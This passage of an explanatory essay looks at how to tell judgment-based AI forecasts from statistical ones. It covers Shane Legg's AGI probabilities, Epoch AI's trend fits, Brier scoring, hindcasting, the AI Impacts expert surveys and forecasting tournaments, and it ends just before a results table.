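# Whether predictions about AI rest on feeling or on statistical evidence, and how to tell

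## What separates a guess, a trend and a model

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover when AI systems will reach some ability, how fast they will improve and what harm they may do. Some come from people who have followed the subject for decades and put a number on what they expect. Others extrapolate from measurements, such as computer chip prices or AI models' scores on standard tests. Many combine the two. All end in a date or a number, so two forecasts can look alike in a headline even when the evidence behind them is very different.

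### Two predictions

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg sets a lower bar for minimal AGI, which only has to handle the mental tasks people ordinarily do. He reserves exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, for "full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

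At the end of 2011, Legg announced on his blog a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He had become interested in AGI in 2001 through a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which led him to expect that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, as CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Ten weeks later he said 65%. His forecast draws on measurable trends, but no formula leads from them to 50% or 65%, so two people could accept both trends and arrive at 20% and 90% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

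The other prediction concerns chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, calculated how much computing performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar, on average, in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. A line fitted to the logarithms of those twelve figures gives growth of 49% a year, and Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* reports a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. A confidence interval reflects the sampling error in an estimate, assuming the statistical model is right. Epoch AI calculated this one by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many artificial samples from the data, allowing repeats, fitting a line to each, and keeping the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes. Anyone with the twelve figures can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer.

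That makes the chip figure easier to check than Legg's, but extending it is still risky. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth of 49% a year would multiply it by 2.2 over two years, with an interval of 1.8 to 2.8. The earlier pace would give 1.1 and the later one 4, both well outside that range. The interval assumes steady growth, so it covers uncertainty about the rate but not the larger uncertainty in this case, which is whether growth is steady at all.

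### Three kinds of forecast

A judgmental forecast, such as Legg's 65%, is a number a person gives after weighing what they know, without using a fixed rule to calculate it. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. For example, someone might use the 49% to predict what a dollar will buy in 2028.

A model with judged inputs combines measurements and opinions in one calculation. For example, a forecaster could predict when minimal AGI will arrive by extending the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude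 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Suppose the forecaster decides that minimal AGI corresponds to a score of 188. The predicted date is then November 2027. A threshold of 202 gives November 2028, and 230 gives November 2030. The slope and the starting point are measurements, but the threshold is a judged input, a number the forecaster chose by opinion because no measurement fixes it. Changing the threshold alone can move minimal AGI from before Legg's deadline to after it, and a reader who sees only the final date cannot tell that it depends on this choice.

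Guesses, trends and models differ only in degree, because choosing which data to fit is itself a judgment. The capabilities index rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others, so it supports two very different extrapolations. The choice of starting date also matters. Epoch AI's *ai chip production* estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and a summary of that estimate, *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You used data from 2024 onward in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* and found growth of 2.5 times a year, which is below that interval.

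Growth estimates of 3.3 and 2.5 times a year can both be right, because they measure different quantities over different years. One covers the computing power of chips sold each quarter, while the earlier one covers total capacity. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a fit that includes that surge is steeper. Over two years, growth of 3.3 times a year would multiply capacity by almost 11, and growth of 2.5 times a year by a little over 6. A statistical test can help locate a break in a series, but the analyst still has to decide whether the surge belongs to the trend.

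Fitted trends also get some results wrong. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 lay above the trend line for reasoning models that preceded Astra, an OpenAI model. A single point above the line may be noise or the start of a steeper trend, and nobody can tell which when it first appears.

Judgment can acquire a track record. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and lists shared information, herding and vested interest among the reasons expert opinion goes wrong. The forecasters could have used that record to correct themselves. A person whose probabilities have matched events over several hundred questions gives better grounds for trust than a newly fitted curve.

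### How to score a forecast

A forecaster with little direct evidence can start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The base rate depends heavily on which class the forecaster picks. Farmer and Lafond assembled cost records for 66 technologies, 53 of which showed a statistically significant decline. Suppose someone wants to use the other 65 technologies to estimate how likely solar modules were to get cheaper. Of those, 52 (80%) showed such a decline. Only three of the nine other energy technologies (33%) did, since that group includes crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. But a solar module is also a semiconductor device, and all four hardware records (100%), for transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes, showed a decline. The data don't determine which class is the right one. The choice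 is harder for AGI, because no past case resembles it closely.

A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule, written in advance, for deciding which observation will make it right or wrong. Legg has come close to supplying one. Under his proposal, a system qualifies as AGI if it passes a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks and if teams of people, with full access to its workings, then search for months without finding a weak point. To turn this into a criterion, someone would have to fix the list of tasks, the length of the search and the size of failure that counts. They would also have to define the deadline, because "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and a system that appears in December 2027 could not complete months of examination before January. These details already matter because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. CNA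 reported that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed it had, while Legg called that premature.

One way to judge a batch of forecasts, once the outcomes are known, is to check their calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and good calibration does not prove much skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

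The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The table shows two imaginary forecasters across five events.

| Event | Outcome | Confident forecaster | Squared gap | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap |
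|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| B | did not happen | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| C | happened | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| D | did not happen | 95% | 0.9025 | 70% | 0.49 |
| E | did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.186 | | 0.150 |

Both forecasters leaned the right way on four events and the wrong way on D. The confident one did far better on the four but still lost, because squaring gives a large error so much weight. If an event has probability q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Both overstating and understating confidence therefore worsen a forecaster's score in the long run. Luck dominates in the short run, and if D had happened, the confident forecaster would have won by 0.006 to 0.070.

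Whether or not minimal AGI arrives before 2028, the outcome can't establish whether 65% was the right probability for Legg to give in November 2026. His forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.12 if it arrives by then and about 0.42 if it doesn't. His earlier forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

### Research on something that does not exist yet

Forecasters cannot measure a system that nobody has built, but they can still do research on it if the work meets four conditions. The work must measure something that exists now, argue for a link between that and the future system, and state a method that others can repeat. It must also be possible to show the work wrong before the system arrives, because a later test would be too late for people who need to prepare.

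The chip trend meets three of these if someone offers it as a study of AGI. It lacks the link, because cheaper computation does not by itself show when a machine will do an ordinary person's mental work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tries to narrow that gap by tracking the length of the tasks models can complete. Legg's 65% is weaker on the method, since someone else can follow his reasoning and still reach a different number.

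Work that lacks one or more of the conditions is speculation, but it can still be useful as a source of hypotheses. According to IT之家, Legg said in 2023 that the first step to unlocking AGI would be training models on more data than a person could experience in a lifetime. Researchers can test what such training does to a model long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

Philosophers have written little about speculation in science, but Peter Achinstein defines it in his book *Speculation* (2019). On his definition, a hypothesis is a speculation for a person if and only if that person does not know that there is evidence for it. The definition covers hypotheses that the person regards as true or as candidates for truth. It depends on what counts as evidence, and Achinstein considers two conceptions, which Samuel Schindler sets out in a review, also titled *Speculation*. On the Bayesian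 conception, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all. Achinstein finds that too weak. He requires that, given the fact, there be a probability greater than one half of an explanatory connection between the fact and the hypothesis, for instance that one correctly explains the other.

Whether Legg's forecast is speculation depends on the conception of evidence. Rising scores on the capabilities index presumably raise the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 by some amount, so on the Bayesian conception anyone who knows about them is no longer speculating. Achinstein's stricter conception requires the hypothesis to be more likely than not, because an explanation of an event can be correct only if the event occurs. If the true probability of minimal AGI before 2028 were exactly 50%, the forecast would remain speculation however much data supported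 it. At 65%, it could stop being speculation. Achinstein means objective probabilities, so a change in Legg's own estimate would not affect the forecast's status. Schindler objects that the threshold is arbitrary, and it does seem odd that crossing 50% should matter so much.

Schindler also objects that the definition depends on what a person happens to know. Someone unaware of the evidence for man-made climate change would wrongly count as speculating about it, when they are merely uninformed. For readers of forecasts, though, this dependence on knowledge is a useful warning. A laboratory may have data that support its prediction, but readers who have not seen the data cannot weigh them, and have to treat the prediction as an opinion until the laboratory publishes the data.

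Achinstein also asks when speculation is permissible. He rejects both the view that scientists should never speculate and the view that they may do so without restraint. He also rejects the moderate position, which he associates with William Whewell and Karl Popper, that scientists may speculate if they test the result, because it leaves open when the test must happen. He prefers standards that vary with the aims and knowledge of the people involved, though Schindler finds him unclear about what these standards are. His objection about timing is a good one, and for forecasts it is met by requiring a test before the event.

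Another category in the book covers assumptions that nobody puts forward as true. Achinstein's example is the imaginary fluid that James Clerk Maxwell used in 1855 to work out the mathematics of electric and magnetic fields. Chris Haufe (2019), in another review titled *Speculation*, objects that Maxwell was no more speculating than Shakespeare was when he made Hamlet a nobleman, and that it makes little sense to ask for evidence of an admitted fiction. Haufe seems right. The steady growth rate in a fitted trend is a similar fiction, since the analyst who draws the line need not believe that growth was equal in every quarter. The sensible test of such an assumption is how accurate the predictions based on it have been.

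### Testing a method on the past

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by giving it only data up to a past date and having it predict what came after. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly declined, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

Their method is a noisy version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock n:

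y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the last m years as the estimate of μ and extends it for τ years. Two things then go wrong. The estimate of μ is slightly off, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast. Meanwhile new shocks arrive and accumulate. Farmer and Lafond derived the expected squared error, in units of the technology's own year-to-year variance:

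(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift, and the fraction in front from estimating the variance. With m = 5, the formula gives a squared error of 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead. The squared error is 25 times as large at ten years, so the typical error, its square root, is five times as large.

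Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts from each possible past year, using only the five most recent yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead, for 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast decline often precedes another. They added a parameter for this persistence and found that a value of 0.63 reproduced the errors across the whole range of horizons.

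For solar modules, they had 33 yearly price changes, with an average decline of about 10% a year, and forecast from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. Without the correction, which means setting the persistence parameter to zero, the same formula gives a chance of between 1% and 2%. With persistence included, the median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt, and the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. The range is so wide, despite the technology's regular history, because it accounts for how badly the same method had missed elsewhere.

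The test has weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond chose the persistence value to match the errors they wanted to explain, although this was a single number fitted to thousands of forecasts. They also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They report that leaving out various parts of the data changed the results little. At the longest horizons, where few records remained, costs fell slightly more slowly than the method predicted. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) addressed the same problem for experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to cumulative production.

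This makes Epoch AI's chip trend look less secure. Fitting a straight line to logarithms assumes that every departure from the line is temporary, while a random walk carries each shock forward permanently. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods. They also cite several studies in which error ranges based on the scatter around a fitted curve proved too narrow. It is hard to say how far their own ranges apply to AI, because they tested unit costs, and a score on an index of abilities may behave differently. Whether AI belongs in the same reference class as transistors and polystyrene is again a matter of judgment, and Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside their method.

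### Five questions for any forecast

A reader can put the same five questions to a survey, a fitted curve or an elaborate model.

1. What did the forecaster measure? The answer should name a quantity, the period it covers and the people who collected it.
2. What did the forecaster judge? Thresholds and starting dates belong here, even when they appear inside an equation.
3. How does the measurement link to the claim? A precise figure for chip prices is still a figure for chip prices.
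4. Has anyone tested the method on outcomes? Either a hindcast or a scored record of earlier predictions will do, provided the cases resemble the new one.
5. What would change the forecast? A forecaster who can name an observation, due next year, that would move the number has given everyone else a way to check it before the deadline.

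## Surveys that ask AI researchers for dates

A survey of experts combines many people's judgmental forecasts into one. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest-running series on AI. It asked researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 when machines would outperform people at everything. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest answers, which date from December 2024. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

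A more recent but much smaller poll gave earlier dates. In the first days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two thirds thought AGI already existed or would exist by about 2031. Some of the difference from 2042 may come from the 22 months between the polls and from their definitions, since AI Impacts' question also covers physical work and requires the machine to be cheaper.

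### What a survey measures

A survey of experts measures what experts think. Its distance from the truth has two parts:

survey result − truth = (survey result − opinion of the whole group) + (opinion of the whole group − truth)

The first bracket includes sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer. If the 103 researchers were a random sample, the 22.3% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%, and four times as many respondents would halve its width. The second bracket is the error of opinion, which would be just as large even if every AI researcher in the world replied and the sampling error vanished. American forecasters of nuclear power costs were wrong in the same direction for decades, and polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

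A narrower confidence interval on a graph is easy to mistake for closer agreement among respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues plotted the combined forecasts from 2022 and 2023 with 95% confidence intervals, and the 2023 interval is visibly narrower. They warn that it narrowed because the sample grew from 738 people to 2,778, not because respondents agreed more. Individual answers still ranged very widely.

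The first bracket also contains an error that sending more invitations won't correct, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, or 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Suppose half of the 10% who reply expect some milestone by 2042. They make up 5% of the people invited, so the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey that Bostrom and Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. In their letter to the hundred most cited researchers, they acknowledged that the results would reflect the field's views only if nearly everybody answered.

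Most researchers invited to take the survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) didn't respond. A reader commented that because the survey also asks about human extinction, researchers who find such concerns silly may not open it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected machines to outperform people sooner. If everyone had responded, the predicted date would therefore probably have been a little earlier.

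The choice of venues may bias the result in the same direction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much the surveyed date would change if company researchers were better represented. These checks make a large distortion unlikely, though people with the same background can still differ in whether they care enough about the subject to reply.

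### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the question affects the answers far more than sampling error does. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks about full automation of labor, the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

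| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in all four rounds it was more than half a century later. In the 2023 round, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. They were mostly different people, so the gap doesn't show that many individuals contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

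Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well make complete automation seem further away.

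*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, offers another explanation for the gap between the two dates, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That misreads the question, in which respondents were told to set adoption aside. Some respondents may have misread it the same way, which would explain part of the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, treated the dates as the researchers' actual views and asked whether they really imagine human jobs lasting for generations after machines outdo people at everything, including AI research. It seems more likely that most respondents had no settled view of either date and put one together from whatever the question brought to mind.

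News reports usually give the earlier date. AI Impacts encouraged this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* by leading with the forecast for tasks, although it admitted that leaving out the answers on occupations biased the figure.

### A year or a probability

Respondents also give different dates depending on whether they are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked a random half of the sample for the years in which a milestone would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half for the probability that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a definite forecast would give consistent answers to both versions.

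In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those asked for years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34. The headline date of 2047, 24 years ahead, combines the two sets of answers. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that mentioning a date 50 years away, as the question about probabilities did, may have made a long wait seem reasonable to respondents.

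In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and extended that rate forward. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median result was 19 years. Researchers had to judge the fraction covered, because nobody has measured the whole distance, so the method only resembles trend extrapolation.

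### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent has to believe in 2047. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set. This is a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, which here start at zero today and rise towards 100%. They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving within t years, the combined forecast for N respondents is

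F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Both steps can affect the result, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each requires judgment calls by the analyst. Fitting matters most for respondents who think the milestone is far off, because the curve then reaches 50% well beyond any date they gave an answer for. A respondent might give the milestone a 3% chance within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 15% within 50. An exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family, can match all three answers to within a percentage point, and it reaches 50% after about 210 years. A lognormal curve, another standard choice, matches them equally well but reaches 50% after about 390 years.

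Averaging can make the headline date sensitive to a few people's answers. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain that the milestone will arrive in 2035, and the other 49 are certain of 2100. The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2035. If two people switch from 2035 to 2100, it reaches 50% in 2100, although the other 98 have not changed their views. Real answers are more spread out, which softens the effect, but wherever the combined curve is nearly flat, a small change of opinion still moves the date a long way. The fall in the date for every occupation, from 2164 to 2116 in a little over a year, may be partly due to this.

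### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The best-known result of the series is that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts had also widened the pool from two publication venues to six, but authors from the new venues had similar views to the rest. Among respondents who supplied years, a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0001, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if opinion had stayed the same.

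Opinion did change, but it may not have become more accurate, and the answers on narrower tasks make the change look less like a careful revision. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions. On average, the dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move, but the wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank by about a third. The contrast is sharper when compared with 2016. Of the 18 tasks that respondents also dated that year, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023, even though the date for doing everything moved earlier.

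### Predictions collected from the past

Before these surveys, Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 95 past predictions that gave a date for the creation of AI. People who choose to publish a date may be more confident or more excited than colleagues who don't, so a collection like this can't represent the opinion of a whole field. However, it can include predictions made much earlier than those a questionnaire can collect.

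Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. This range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people but so distant that few will check whether the prediction came true.

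The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Grace noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread one of eight columns that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts, but it does not show that they predict better, and the experts still disagree with one another.

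In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined several well-known cases and also judged experts' dates for AI to be generally unreliable. A reader objected that the cases were chosen with hindsight, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's prediction was included because he had turned out partly right.

AI Impacts' surveys only partly fit the idea that AI is always about 20 years away. The predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so only the last two fall between 15 and 25. But the predicted date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, whereas it would have moved one year later every year if researchers had always answered "20 years".

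### How the dates compare with events

Mathematics has provided the clearest test so far. VentureBeat reported that respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. A year later, the forecast for a Millennium-type problem had moved to about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, 21 months after researchers gave that answer, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations that describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so it had reached the milestone for publishable theorems too.

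A 50% date of 2054 still allows for an earlier arrival, with a chance of about 4% by September 2026 if the chance were the same every year. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. With 39 tasks in the survey, one or two surprises of this size would not prove the answers badly calibrated. Still, the dates for the two maths milestones were off by about two decades or more, and the second survey moved one of those dates later, less than two years before OpenAI's announcement.

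A fair score would have to cover all the tasks, including those that need a robot. That is difficult because AI Impacts counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that no laboratory has demonstrated may still be feasible, since perhaps none has tried it. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. If 2028 passes without a public example, people could still argue about whether the forecast was right. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids much of this problem by asking for forecasts of figures that someone will later publish.

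### The case for asking anyway

AI Impacts does not claim that its dates are highly reliable. Grace defends them by arguing that governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they decide to speed it up or regulate it. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather they used the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis.

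A survey can also show how much a field disagrees, which a single forecaster cannot. Because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost the same since 2016, changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in the respondents. Framing affects these comparisons less than it affects the dates themselves, since a shift in opinion moves the answers to both versions of a question. In 2023, even the version that drew the later answer gave 34 years, less than the 37 years for both versions combined in 2022.

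Surveys are also harder to cherry-pick than quotations. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists dates that well-known figures have given for AGI, from 2026 or 2027 for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to 2040 or later for the researcher Yann LeCun. A writer can support almost any story by choosing among them. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach from a list of venues fixed in advance, so it can't pick respondents for their views. A writer can still choose between the survey's two dates, 2042 and 2098, so anyone who quotes one should quote the other.

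## Contests that score forecasts against outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast such as "50% by 2042" for many years, and by then people may disagree about what the question meant. Forecasts with exact wording and near deadlines are easier to check, and since 2021 several contests have collected them. A vaguer prediction can also be tested if someone supplies the missing details before the deadline.

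### Making Anthropic's prediction checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy, and in a blog post about them it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. That November Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organization, tried to turn the statement into a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

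Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's descriptions that powerful AI could carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The probability was harder to infer, because Anthropic "expected" powerful AI in its blog post but told the White House only that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt settled on about 50%.

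Greenblatt also worked out what should happen before July 2027 if the prediction was right. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | a day's work |
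| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

Anthropic did not supply these signs, so a missed one might only mean that Greenblatt had reconstructed its view badly.

His own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%. He relied mainly on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Extending that trend gave tasks of 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of a whole engineering job, and he expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's entry for March. He said in advance that he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if events kept up with the table until June.

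Progress has since been faster than he forecast. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI could often complete software projects that would take a person months, if the results were easy to check and the work needed no new ideas. He had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but now thought it could handle tasks around 20 times as long. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

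In November METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's estimate is hard to match to a row of the table, because the table describes engineers rather than overall progress. But Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By that conversion, METR's estimate is closer to the later rows than to his own forecast.

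Amodei's prediction is still open, and his dates have slipped a little. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called it likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", which would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), his co-founder Jack Clark previously favored 2028 as the year when AI that can fully improve itself would become possible, but now thinks 2027 is more likely.

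If powerful AI arrives in October 2027, Anthropic's prediction will be wrong under Greenblatt's rule, even though it was much closer than any forecast of the 2040s, because a yes-or-no score doesn't measure the size of the miss. The prediction could also fail because companies chose to slow down, as Amodei (2026) urged them to do in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In that case, the failure would be little evidence of how fast the technology could have moved.

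### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, set its questions and deadlines at the start. Its participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning before giving their final forecasts. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament is best known for its probabilities of human extinction, but many of its 172 questions had much nearer deadlines.

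Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions settled by September 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

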